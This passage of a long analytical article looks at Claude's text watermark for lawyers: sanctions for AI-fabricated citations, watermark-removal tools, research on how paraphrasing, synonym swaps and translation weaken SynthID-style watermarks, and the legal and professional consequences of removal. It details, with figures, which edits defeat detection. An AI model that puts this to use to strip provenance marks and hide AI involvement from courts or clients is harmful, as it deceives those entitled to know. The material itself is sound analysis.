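Some of these reasons have much more merit than others. A client who has forbidden AI is entitled to have that instruction followed, and Opinion 512 requires lawyers to tell clients about their AI use if the client asks or the engagement terms require it. Hiding AI use in these cases breaches the lawyer's duty, even if the work is good. So does billing six hours for a memo that took two. A client who wants a discount has a weaker claim if the parties agreed a fixed fee and the lawyer spent the saved hours on checking, but the parties should negotiate that openly.

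The published orders give little support to the fear of hostile judges. Will, for example, described AI as a powerful and acceptable tool in the same order that demanded an explanation from Rollo. The fear still has some basis, because judges have discretion and it is hard to prove that a brief lost because of how it was written.

Firms also face pressure to use AI. Techdirt reports that many in-house lawyers now say they will hire only firms that do, but doubts that this blanket preference serves their companies, because some AI tools may put confidential information at risk. A firm whose clients disagree about AI has reason to emphasise its use to some and play it down to others.

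#### What concealment costs

Hiding the cause of an error in a filing usually makes things worse for the lawyer. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they asked to correct their brief. Vaquill quotes both opinions.

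Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a pleading with fabricated quotations and told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the quotations came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour. His explanation could not be put down to carelessness, although the fabricated quotations might have been.

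A sanctioned lawyer can also lose later work. In 2026 a Massachusetts state court refused to let an out-of-state lawyer named Morgan appear in *Wilder v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*. A federal judge had sanctioned Morgan in February 2025 over motions with hallucinated citations. The Massachusetts judge said that this episode and Morgan's failure to review motions filed over his signature were ample grounds for the refusal.

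All this evidence comes from lawyers who were caught, nearly all of them because somebody looked up a citation. A lawyer who hid AI use in an accurate brief would not appear in any database. The cases therefore show very little about whether lawyers benefit from hiding AI use when their work is accurate. Until August 2026, a suspicious client could also find almost no sign of AI use in the text itself, apart from its style.

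The watermark changes that part of the calculation because it can reveal that a lawyer used Claude even when nothing is wrong with the work. It therefore affects lawyers most when their use of Claude is all they have to hide. The effect is small while Anthropic restricts access to its detector, but the brief will still be on the public docket in 2028, and the lawyer can't know who will have access to the detector then. A lawyer might respond by disclosing the use of Claude, by choosing a tool that doesn't watermark its text, or by trying to remove the watermark, though trying to remove it raises separate questions about the lawyer's duties.

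### Does responsibility make the watermark unnecessary?

Jay Madheswaran thinks lawyers are worrying about the wrong thing. "If your AI can't survive disclosure, that's a problem," he told Ramirez, adding that a firm that collapses because its AI use became visible wasn't doing a good job. Ramirez says Rule 11 is about whether lawyers read what they filed, not which software they used. On this view, a watermark doesn't change a lawyer's responsibility, because the lawyer has signed the document and must be able to defend every line.

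Madheswaran is the chief executive of Eve, which sells AI to law firms that represent plaintiffs, and Ramirez was writing in Eve's newsletter. Both would benefit if lawyers stopped worrying about visible AI use. Still, the argument is largely right about how courts assign blame.

In *State v. Smith*, for example, the court referred the lawyer for discipline without knowing whether AI was involved. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's figures, 321 list the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so in roughly four cases out of five the courts dealt with the problem without establishing which tool had caused it. Only 14 entries name Claude.

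Holding lawyers responsible is less effective at preventing the errors. More than three years after *Mata*, lawyers still file invented law, and the cost of checking helps explain why. Suppose a brief cites 30 authorities and each takes ten minutes to check. The full check takes five hours, or $2,000 at $400 an hour. If the lawyer works for a fixed fee and thinks only about a $3,000 fine, the median in Vaquill's count, skipping the check looks cheaper unless the chance of being fined is above two in three. Losing the case, the client or the right to appear is a much stronger deterrent, but a lawyer with a filing due at midnight may not think of it.

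The invented numbers make carelessness look somewhat more profitable than it is, because a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for time spent checking. The temptation to skip checking is greatest where the client has fixed or cut the fee, perhaps because AI was supposed to make the job cheap.

Better tools may also weaken the habit of checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research systems. The falling number of cases suggests that today's models do better. But a lawyer who has checked 200 citations without finding a bad one will probably check the next one less carefully.

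Readers cannot tell from a brief whether anyone checked its citations. A brief in which 14 of 60 cases are invented looks the same as one with 60 real cases until someone looks them up. Opposing counsel is often the first to do so, at their own client's expense. The New York lawyers eventually received an award of almost $39,000 for that work, but only after the other side had been evasive.

A watermark does little to fix these weaknesses in relying on the signature. A brief drafted with AI will carry the same mark whether the lawyer spent five hours checking the citations or none. If most lawyers come to draft with AI, a clerk who used the mark to decide which briefs to check would check most of them. Looking up the citations finds bad ones directly, and it works on briefs written with any model or without one.

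Madheswaran and Ramirez are right, then, that a watermark is close to irrelevant to the accuracy of a brief. Their argument fails where someone is entitled to know how a document was produced. A lawyer's willingness to defend each line does not tell a judge who has ordered disclosure, or a client who has forbidden AI, whether AI was used.

Witness evidence is the clearest case. Bot Mutiny reports that in an English assault prosecution, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking the statement against the transcript would not have fixed the problem, because a victim's statement is supposed to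 convey what the victim feels, and the officer had asked Copilot to make it as moving as possible.

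## Judging what a watermark remover does

A lawyer who doesn't want Claude's watermark in a filed brief can easily find software that promises to remove it. On 13 August 2026, days after Anthropic's announcement, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described new web tools alongside older services that help text evade AI detectors. The best-known tool, an open-source project by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, already had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count above 14,000 by 19 August. Users give a star with one click, so the count measures interest in the project, not how well it works.

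Meyer says he supports attribution but objects to a technique that "treats authorship as a binary thing", because Claude leaves its watermark whether it wrote a text or only helped edit it. That is a fair objection to reading a positive result as proof of authorship. Meyer built the first version of his tool in about five hours and doesn't guarantee that the tool removes a watermark.

SC Media was summarising a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, which found that almost none of the removers had proof that they work. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of them against Anthropic's detector since then.

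### Characters, metadata and words

Many removers delete hidden characters or file metadata, which SC Media notes is much easier than removing a watermark carried by the choice of words. Neither step affects Claude's watermark, because the words stay the same.

A lawyer can check a watermark remover without a detector by using ordinary document comparison software to compare the text before and after. If no words have changed, the statistical watermark is intact, even if the tool reports that it removed a watermark. The tool may have correctly reported deleting invisible characters, but word processors and web pages insert these for ordinary reasons.

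The watermark can be weakened only by changing the words. On 13 August, SC Media reported that Meyer had admitted his tool could not yet do this rewriting. Six days later, Stanciuc wrote that it did rewrite text. A new version released on 14 August probably explains the difference. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скрытые символы. Метаданные файлов. Программа Watermarks Remover очищает контент от меток ИИ* that the tool now uses a second language model against SynthID. A review of a remover is therefore reliable only for the version the reviewer tried.

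Rewriting can also add a new mark. IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting, includes a warning that EU law may require a remover that regenerates text with AI to mark its output. Even if the seller ignores that law, the rewritten brief will contain a new Claude watermark if the service runs on a marked Claude model.

A test of image tools in China shows how a remover can appear to work while leaving a watermark in place. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes how reporters from the Southern Metropolis Daily tried several paid tools. They first posted AI-generated pictures of jewellery on social platforms, which labelled them as AI within ten minutes. After the tools processed the same pictures, the labels no longer appeared. But an engineer told the newspaper that the tools only altered the metadata and roughened the image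 texture, and that a genuine hidden watermark would survive both. The platforms had relied mainly on checking the metadata.

A buyer of a text remover could make the same mistake by checking the result with a classifier such as GPTZero, because a lower score would show only that the style had changed.

### Why a seller cannot show success

To prove that a remover works on Claude's text, a seller would have to run Anthropic's detector on the same document and get a positive result before treatment and a negative one after. Sellers have no key, and Anthropic does not list them among the groups eligible for its private preview.

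The first of the two tests matters as much as the second. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated*, reports that Anthropic itself describes the mark as weak in some kinds of text, including text that is short, factual or lightly corrected. A seller who demonstrates a remover on a two-paragraph letter may be taking credit for removing a mark that no detector would have found.

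A more careful seller could watermark an open model's answers with the published SynthID-Text method and their own key, then show that the remover defeats the watermark. This would be evidence about the family of methods that Claude's watermark belongs to, but it would not cover Claude's particular settings or Anthropic's threshold, which are not public.

Even a watermark remover with a proven success rate of 95% would fail for one customer in 20, and customers could not tell whether it had failed for them. A later detector might also find a watermark that an earlier one missed.

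### How editing weakens the pattern

Because each score in the published SynthID-Text depends on a token and the four before it, five tokens in a row must survive an edit to preserve one piece of evidence. Delbianco and colleagues calculate the effect of replacing tokens at random. If the editor replaces a share δ of them, the share of the signal that remains is (1 − δ)^5. The amount of text needed for the same score grows with the inverse square of that share:

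| Tokens replaced at random | Signal remaining | Text needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times as much |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 33% | 9.3 times |
| 30% | 17% | 35 times |

Delbianco and colleagues confirmed the formula in a simulation of a simple one-round tournament. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector could still find 95% of marked texts with up to about 14% of the tokens replaced in texts of 2,000 tokens, and 20% in texts of 4,000. A provider that assumed the detector could recognise the undamaged stretches and ignore the rest would overestimate these limits by a factor of nearly two.

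A lawyer's own revisions usually weaken the watermark less than these figures suggest, because people tend to rewrite some sentences and leave others alone, and an untouched sentence keeps nearly all of its evidence of the watermark. The formula doesn't cover deletion, paraphrase or translation.

The simulated detector could answer "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". When the researchers replaced 40% of the tokens in watermarked texts of 1,600 tokens, the share of "supported" results fell from 87.7% to 3.3%, but 87.9% of the results were inconclusive. If Anthropic reported results this way, a lawyer who had used a remover would probably get an inconclusive result, which neither side could use, rather than a document that tested clean.

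### Nine edits to SynthID-Text

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports the most detailed test of removing SynthID-Text watermarks. The researchers generated watermarked answers to 100 general writing prompts and applied nine kinds of automatic edit, from swapping words to translating the text into another language and back. The most successful edit, paraphrasing with a program called Pegasus, removed the watermark from 14% of the texts by their count.

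That figure makes the watermark look much harder to remove than it was. Marked texts scored 0.563 on average and unmarked texts 0.501. Ng and colleagues counted a removal as successful only if the score fell below 0.5, but about half of unmarked texts would fail that test.

A working detector would set its threshold above almost all unmarked text. If unmarked scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that Ng and colleagues report (0.009), a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.522. The fourth column below uses the same approximation to estimate how many edited texts such a detector would miss. The last column gives the average number of errors that a grammar checker found in each text:

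| Edit | Average score | Below 0.5, as reported | Below 0.522, estimated | Errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | not reported | 1% | 2.3 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.510 | 11% | 91% | 24.4 |
| Simple paraphrase | 0.512 | 5% | 89% | 24.1 |
| Swapping words | 0.512 | 9% | 87% | 9.9 |
| Deleting words | 0.514 | 3% | 81% | 5.5 |
| Translating into German and back | 0.526 | 2% | 38% | 2.2 |
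| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 0.538 | 14% | 34% | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase by BART | 0.544 | 3% | 17% | 0.9 |

On this estimate, several edits that supposedly failed would have defeated the detector on most texts, and Pegasus would have been one of the less effective methods. The Pegasus figure is the least certain. Scores for Pegasus varied more than four times as widely as those of unmarked text, as they would if the program had shortened the texts. Shorter texts need a higher threshold, so a detector might have missed more of them than the table shows.

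The four edits that lowered the average watermark score most also damaged the prose. Replacing words with synonyms increased the number of errors more than tenfold. Ng and colleagues suggest that detectors could treat a borderline score combined with unusually poor writing as a possible sign of tampering. The Coders Blog, a weak secondary source, reports something similar for images: forensic software often detects that a remover has processed a picture. But bad prose would be weak evidence against a lawyer, because many people write badly without using any software.

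### Rewriting by newer models

BART and Pegasus are much smaller and older than today's chat models, which can reword a passage without filling it with mistakes. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase watermarked answers from a small open model. They tested several watermarks, including their own version of the green list, but not SynthID-Text. The detector for their version, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts, found fewer than 10% of the paraphrased answers. They concluded that none of the watermarks they tested was reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

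Replacing 30% of the nouns, verbs and other eligible words with synonyms did far less harm. Given enough text, the detectors for most of the watermarks still found more than 85% of the marked answers. The apparent conflict with the estimate for synonyms in the table above comes from differences between the watermarks. Luan and colleagues' green-list version adds a strong bonus to green tokens and looks back only two tokens, so each changed word destroys less evidence. When they made the method look back four tokens, as SynthID-Text does, less of the mark survived.

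Other studies found that more of the watermark survived a paraphrase. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The researchers trained three sub-networks to prefer words from a secret green list, so that the owner could recognise text from a stolen copy of the model. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, paraphrase the marked texts.

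*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) presents a watermark designed to survive rewording. It sorts the vocabulary into four groups by meaning, and the key selects a group instead of an individual word. If a paraphrase changes "wrong" to "mistaken", the new word will probably belong to the same group and still fit the pattern. The random numbers for the next words also depend on the groups of the preceding words, so the paraphrase may leave those numbers unchanged too. Ai and He compared this method with an ordinary green list, using a paraphrasing program called DIPPER at three settings that reorder the text to different degrees.

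The table shows the share of marked texts that the detectors found before and after paraphrasing. After paraphrasing, all the thresholds were meant to produce about 1% false positives:

| Study and watermark | Program that paraphrased | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues, modified green list | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna | over 99% | under 10% |
| Ai and He, ordinary green list | DIPPER | 99.5% | 31% to 48% |
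| Ai and He, groups of meaning | DIPPER | 100% | 54% to 59% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues, OLMoE model | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues, DeepSeek model | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 57.0% |

Part of the difference comes from the paraphrasing programs, which varied widely in ability across these studies. A program that keeps more of the original phrases leaves more of the pattern. The watermark's design also matters. The one te Lintelo and colleagues use has the same green list throughout a text, so a green word that survives the paraphrase can still count even if its neighbours have changed. In SynthID-Text, the four tokens before the word would also have to stay the same.

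Ai and He measured how looking further back affects detection in their own method. When another program had replaced half the tokens, their detector found 72% of marked texts if the method looked back three tokens, but only 15% if it looked back eight. But they explain that if the method looks back over very few tokens, its random choices repeat more often and the writing may become less coherent.

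None of these experiments used Claude's watermark or legal documents. If Claude's watermark also depends on the previous four tokens, a thorough rewrite by a capable model would probably leave too little of it to detect in most passages. The effect of light rewording is much harder to predict, especially in a long brief. If Anthropic switched to a design like that of Ai and He, more of the watermark would survive rewriting, and today's tests would be a poor guide to text from later Claude models.

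### Why no watermark can resist every attack

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument that an attacker can remove any watermark of this kind if they can make small random changes to a text and judge whether the changed text is still as good as before. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality has held up, and repeats this many times.

After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the original request. A detector with a low false positive rate cannot flag most of those answers, since people or other models could have written them. The attacker's text will therefore probably test negative, even though the attacker never had the key or the detector.

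The argument assumes that there is a dependable judge of quality and that small changes can turn one good text into practically any other without producing a bad one along the way. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the argument rules out a guarantee that a watermark will withstand every attacker of this kind, but doesn't make every watermark in use worthless.

In legal work, the assumption of a dependable judge is the harder of the two to meet. A language model may be able to tell whether a travel article is still good after a change. But an indemnity clause is still good only if its legal effect is the same, and only a lawyer who knows the deal can decide that. This gives the watermark limited protection, because text whose wording can vary so little contains little of the watermark to begin with.

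Defenders of watermarks reply that a mark is still useful if removing it takes more effort than most people will put in. This argument is convincing when someone pastes in text without thinking about detection. It is weaker when someone is deliberately hiding their use of AI, because they can get a paraphrase with one more request to a chat model.

A court that tested many filings would therefore be more likely to catch lawyers who had not tried to hide their use of Claude than those who had set out to deceive the court. A judge who treated a positive result as a sign of dishonesty would often be wrong.

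### What automatic rewriting does to a legal text

Sellers often promise that a rewrite keeps the meaning. Researchers usually check this with software that scores how similar two texts are, but Delbianco and colleagues warn that such scores can miss a negation or a changed name. "The Tenant may assign this lease" and "The Tenant may not assign this lease" differ by one word and have opposite effects. In the experiment by Ng and colleagues, the texts full of awkward synonyms still had an average similarity of 0.89 to the originals, on a scale where an identical text scores 1.

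Terms of art are especially at risk, because a good general-purpose paraphrase varies its vocabulary, while a contract needs to use the same term throughout. A rewriter may turn "the Tenant" into "the lessee" in one clause and "the occupier" in the next, and someone could then argue that the parties meant different people. It may turn "consideration" into "payment", although a promise can be consideration without any payment. In a brief, "abuse of discretion" could become "misuse of judgment", and the lawyer would then be asking an appeals court to apply a standard of review that doesn't exist.

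A rewriter can do even more damage to quotations, because changing words inside quotation marks makes an accurate quotation false. An AI tool had also revised the brief with fabricated quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Changing a quotation doesn't help remove the mark, because Claude had almost no choice of words when quoting exactly.

The lawyer must therefore check the passage again after the rewrite, even if someone checked it carefully before. Suppose Claude's 1,000 words in the brief contain 50 sentences, and comparing each one with the earlier version and its source takes two minutes. The second check takes 100 minutes and costs about $670 at $400 an hour. The lawyer could have rewritten much of the passage in that time, and would have better understood how each change affected the argument.

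Using an online remover also puts confidentiality at risk, because the tool receives the text of the brief, which may include a client's trade secrets or an unfiled settlement position. SC Media also warns of a supply chain risk, which is that outside software may expose a firm to malicious code. A free tool from an unfamiliar developer warrants at least the checks that the firm would apply to any other AI product.

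The firm's technical staff can read the code of an open-source tool, but the tool may still send the text to a language model on someone else's server. Some browser-based tools also upload the text, while others process it entirely on the user's computer, and users can't tell which from the label "browser-based". The same uncertainty applies to the free browser-based tool that IT之家 reports from Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches entrepreneurs about AI.

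Watermark detectors raise a similar problem, since they usually require the user to upload the document. Luan and colleagues designed their system so that an organisation can test a confidential text without showing it to the company that holds the key. The organisation sends the tokens in disguised form, gets back the keyed values and calculates the result itself. A rewriting service can't work on disguised text, because its language model has to process the actual sentences to reword them. A firm can avoid sending the text to an outside company only by running the rewriting model on its own machines.

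## Deciding whether to keep, disclose or remove a mark

Lawyers remove some of the watermark whenever they change the wording of a Claude draft. The legal significance depends on why they do it. Rewriting a draft because the argument is out of order is ordinary legal work, but having software reword a sound draft so that a judge or client won't learn about Claude is hiding AI use. Guillaume Meyer, who made the best-known removal tool, supplies software that other people can use for this purpose.

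No law in the EU, Britain or the United States seems to forbid removing a text watermark as such. But lawyers who remove one risk breaking orders, promises or professional duties.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The wording of Article 50(2) of the AI Act places the marking duty on companies that provide AI systems. Edwards concludes that Meyer breaches nothing in the Act, because this duty doesn't extend to third parties who don't make AI systems. For the same reason, a lawyer who rewrites Claude's text, by hand or with a tool, doesn't breach Article 50(2).

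The law is less clear for someone who offers a removal tool, because a tool that rewrites text with AI may itself have to mark the result. The exception for standard editing probably wouldn't apply, because the tool has to change a large share of the words to remove a watermark. This is an inference, and Edwards doesn't discuss the point.

The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to prohibit the intentional removal of metadata markings, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research. They can do this in their terms, their acceptable use policy or the product's documentation. The clause doesn't mention watermarks, although *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the Code as making providers forbid users to remove them. A summary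 on Mondaq of what seems to be an earlier draft describes a rule about markings in general, which may explain the confusion.

A separate rule in the Code does cover text watermarks. Signatories may not sell or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". The rule binds Anthropic and Google, which signed the Code, but not developers who didn't. Signatories can presumably still sell ordinary chat models, which can paraphrase a marked text but don't have circumvention as their purpose.

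### When a law firm must label its own text

Article 50(4) can bind law firms directly because it applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems in their work. Deployers must tell readers that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines explaining these conditions. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated readers can get it, even if they have to pay. Private professional correspondence doesn't count. Matters of public interest include the administration of justice, public health, and economic developments that people may debate.

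Most legal work is therefore outside Article 50(4). The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include a consultant's AI-manipulated advice to a client on regulatory compliance, which is hard to distinguish from a lawyer's advice letter. The guidelines don't discuss briefs, and a brief on a public docket is a less clear case because anyone can read it and it concerns the administration of justice. But lawyers file briefs to persuade a court, not to inform the public, so the duty probably doesn't apply.

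An article on the firm's website about a new judgment is much more likely to need a label. The firm can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including the facts. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither is a quick look by a person after another AI has done the review. The firm should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

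The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. Suppose a partner approves an article on Friday, and on Monday the marketing team runs it through an AI rewriting tool to remove Claude's watermark. If the tool changes the substance, the firm loses the exception and must label the article to disclose the AI use, or presumably have the partner review it again.

Leaving the watermark in place doesn't satisfy Article 50(4), because readers must be able to notice the disclosure without technical tools. Barnes & Thornburg warn companies that Anthropic's mark fulfils only Anthropic's own duty, and advise them to keep proof of the human review. Signatories to the Code need a review policy but not a record of each review. Still, a firm that saves the partner's comments on the draft will find it much easier to answer a regulator.

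### What Anthropic's terms forbid

Edwards thought Anthropic's terms of service were more likely than the AI Act to restrict the removal of watermarks. However, Anthropic's usage policy and the rules on use in its consumer and business terms don't mention watermarks.

Edwards thinks a clause in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) against "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" could cover removal. That reading is possible but strained, because the clause is about disrupting the service, and its other examples are malware, spam and attacks that overload it. Rewording a paragraph in Word does nothing to the service. The same terms forbid using Claude's output "to deceive any person". That rule fits the case of a lawyer who misleads a judge much better, and the lawyer would breach it whether or not they removed the mark.

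These terms are older than the watermark. They date from October 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same version in force a year later.

Law firms with business accounts come under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which have no clause about protective measures. The terms forbid reverse engineering, which might cover someone who worked out the watermark's pattern from thousands of answers but would probably not cover someone who paraphrased one. Customers own their output under these terms, which supports their freedom to rewrite it. Anthropic also defends paying customers against intellectual property claims over Claude's output, except to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own changes, so rewriting can reduce this protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add nothing about watermarks.

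Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone, including lawyers who use Claude inside another company's product. According to ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It forbids people to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", so a lawyer who ignored a disclosure order would presumably break this rule too. Another rule forbids bypassing "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in Anthropic's products. The watermark might count as a capability, but the examples given are getting around the login process and tricking the model into harmful answers, so using a separate tool on finished text seems to fall outside the rule.

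The policy's rule on legal advice matters more in practice. When Claude's output advises an individual about a specific legal matter, or is a legal document for that person to sign or file, a qualified person must review it. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce it, though the lawyer needn't name Claude. A lawyer who has Claude draft a private client's will must therefore tell the client that AI helped, even if the client doesn't ask. Internal research and drafting are exempt unless they are the advice the client receives.

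Anthropic could add a rule against removal at any time, and updates to its commercial terms normally take effect 30 days after it posts them. Edwards says a user who broke such a rule could lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract, but doubts that Anthropic would sue Meyer and provoke more anger online.

### Hacking, copyright and advertising law

Edwards also considers section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to make or supply tools for hacking or for attacks that overload a computer system. Edwards thinks removal tools probably aren't illegal under such laws, because intent would be hard to prove. Under official guidance, prosecutors also consider whether a case is in the public interest, which Edwards expects to depend partly on whether the developer made money from the tool. A more basic obstacle is that a person who rewords a text they already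 have doesn't break into anyone's computer, so the tool isn't being used for a hacking offence.

In the United States, section 1202 of the Copyright Act might be relevant to removing a mark. It forbids intentionally removing copyright management information, such as a work's title, author, owner and terms of use, without the copyright owner's authority. The ban applies only if the remover knows, or in a civil case has reason to know, that the removal will enable or conceal copyright infringement.

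Claude's watermark fits that definition poorly because it names no author or owner. Anthropic also assigns its rights in the output to the customer, so its permission would rarely matter. ArentFox Schiff note that, under US Copyright Office guidance, copyright doesn't protect text created solely from prompts, so there is no copyright in that text to infringe.

A claim is easier to imagine if someone copies an article that another firm had polished with Claude, then rewords it to hide the copying. The other firm would still have to convince a court that a pattern without a name in it is copyright management information, and would do better to sue over the copying itself. All of this is inference from the statute, since no court seems to have decided the question.

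Advertising law is probably a greater risk for people who sell watermark removers. Barnes & Thornburg explain that American law imposes no general duty to disclose AI-generated content, but that the ordinary rules against misleading consumers still apply. Without access to the detector, a seller who promises to remove Claude's watermark can't check that it is gone. A law firm also risks breaking those rules if it advertises that its lawyers write every word of its newsletter and then uses software to hide Claude's part in it.

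### How the professional rules apply

The American Bar Association's Model Rules don't mention watermarks. The most relevant general prohibitions are Rule 8.4(c), which forbids dishonesty and misrepresentation, and Rule 3.4(a), which bars lawyers from unlawfully altering or concealing material that may be evidence.

| What the lawyer does | Likely result | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies that nobody used AI, knowing that someone did | Breach, even if the watermark is still there | Settled |
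| Falsely tells a client who asks that the work involved no AI | Breach | Settled |
| Rewords the only copy of a document that the firm must preserve | Probably a breach | The duty to preserve is settled, but its application to a watermark is inferred |
| Removes the mark so that a planned false answer will be believed | Probably a breach | Inferred from the rule against dishonesty |
| Removes the mark when no one has asked about AI or is entitled to know | Probably no breach | Inferred from the lack of a general duty to disclose |

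Removing the mark would also make a false statement harder to excuse. A lawyer who ran the brief through a remover before signing the wrong certificate will struggle to claim it was a mistake made in a hurry. Edwards expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat evidence of a removal tool as "quite a smoking gun", and a disciplinary panel might well do the same.

The watermark consists of the words, so rewording a document can destroy evidence that a party has a duty to preserve. Suppose two companies dispute whether a manager wrote a memo or had Claude write it. If an employee rewords the only copy, nobody can test the original wording, but editing a duplicate does no such harm. In *Claude AI watermarking*, Lutz (2026), general counsel at the contract software company Summize, asks whether opposing counsel could demand to know which parts of a document a lawyer wrote, and answers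 that nobody knows yet. Until courts decide such questions, a firm that expects a dispute should keep the version that came from Claude.

### The case for removing a misleading mark

The best argument for removing a mark is that it can make lawyers' own work look like an AI's. A lawyer whose first language is French might spend a week writing an argument in English, then ask Claude to make it read more smoothly. Every idea is the lawyer's, but Claude has chosen enough of the words for the text to test positive for a watermark. A judge who hears of the result may conclude that Claude wrote the argument.

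*The Ghost in the Text*, a note by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, criticises the mark on similar grounds and calls it "a compliance artifact, not a provenance tool". If no order or client requires disclosure, a lawyer who removes the mark is only trying to prevent a false conclusion. Lawyers also often delete metadata from files. Edwards does so with every Word document before posting it online, and few people would call that dishonest.

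This is a strong reason not to treat the mark as proof of authorship, but a weaker reason to use a remover. The mark indicates that Claude processed the text, and in this example it did. Deleting metadata doesn't change the lawyer's words, but a remover replaces some of them, often with another model's. The text would then contain even less of the lawyer's own wording, and the lawyer would have to check it again. The draft from before Claude's edits would also be much better evidence of authorship than a negative test.

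The lawyer could instead compare that draft with Claude's version and adopt only the useful changes. This also weakens the mark and again leaves the wording mostly the lawyer's. If the reader is likely to care, the lawyer can add a sentence explaining that AI improved the English but did not develop the argument, which is more than the reader could learn from the watermark.

### Four decisions

#### A brief under a disclosure order

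If the judge in the running example has made an order like Magistrate Judge Mitchell's, which requires the lawyer to name the AI tool and highlight the passages it prepared, the lawyer should comply and leave the mark in place. The highlighting should include sentences that the lawyer changed slightly, because the tool still prepared them.

Using a remover wouldn't shorten this disclosure and could lengthen it. The Delaware order in *An v. Archblock* defines generative AI broadly enough to include a remover that rewrites text with a language model. Under such a definition, the lawyer would have to disclose the remover too.

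The duty to obey the order is settled, but it may be less clear whether the order covers 2,000 words the lawyer wrote if Claude corrected a few commas in them. Disclosing the proofreading takes only one line and avoids a dispute about the order's scope.

#### A client who forbids AI

Suppose a client's engagement terms forbid generative AI, and an associate who hadn't read them used Claude for part of a memo. The partner should tell the client, offer to have someone redo that part without AI, and not charge for the extra work.

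The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481, from 2018, requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error. An error is material if it would reasonably lead the client to consider ending the relationship, even if it did no harm. Using a forbidden tool probably counts as a material error, although the opinion predates generative AI.

Removing the watermark would also conceal the breach. If the remover ran online, the firm would be sending the client's information to a second outside service, and the ban may have been meant to keep it away from such services. Switching to a model without a watermark would break the same promise. Edwards advises people whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark to avoid Claude even for part of the work. That advice also suits this client's next matter.

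#### A contract with an inherited clause

Suppose an associate uses Claude to draft an indemnity clause in 2026, and another lawyer includes the clause, still watermarked, in a lease in 2029. The tenant's lawyers test the lease for a watermark, get a positive result and complain.

The lawyer should keep the clause if it suits the deal. Lutz points out that the watermark doesn't affect whether a clause is good or enforceable, though it may change how the other side sees the drafting. Rewording the clause only to remove the mark could change its legal effect. Article 50(4) doesn't apply, because nobody is publishing the lease to inform the public.

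The lawyer must still answer questions truthfully. The lawyer can say "The clause comes from our template, and I don't know how its first author wrote it" if that's true, but can't say that no AI touched the lease. If the tenant wants a warranty that neither side used AI, the lawyer should refuse it or limit it to what the client and firm know. Lutz recommends recording who created, edited, reviewed and approved important documents. A short note in the template bank with these details would answer the tenant's question.

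#### A Claude draft that the lawyer rewrites

If a lawyer asks Claude for a first draft of a brief, then cuts half of it, reorganises the rest and spends two days rewriting the sentences, little of the watermark may be left. The lawyer can file the brief without worrying about that, because no rule requires lawyers to give up improvements to a brief in order to preserve a software company's mark.

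Even if none of Claude's sentences remained in the brief, a lawyer in the federal District of Nebraska still couldn't certify that no generative AI program was used in drafting it. A firm with a duty to preserve drafts would also have to keep Claude's version.

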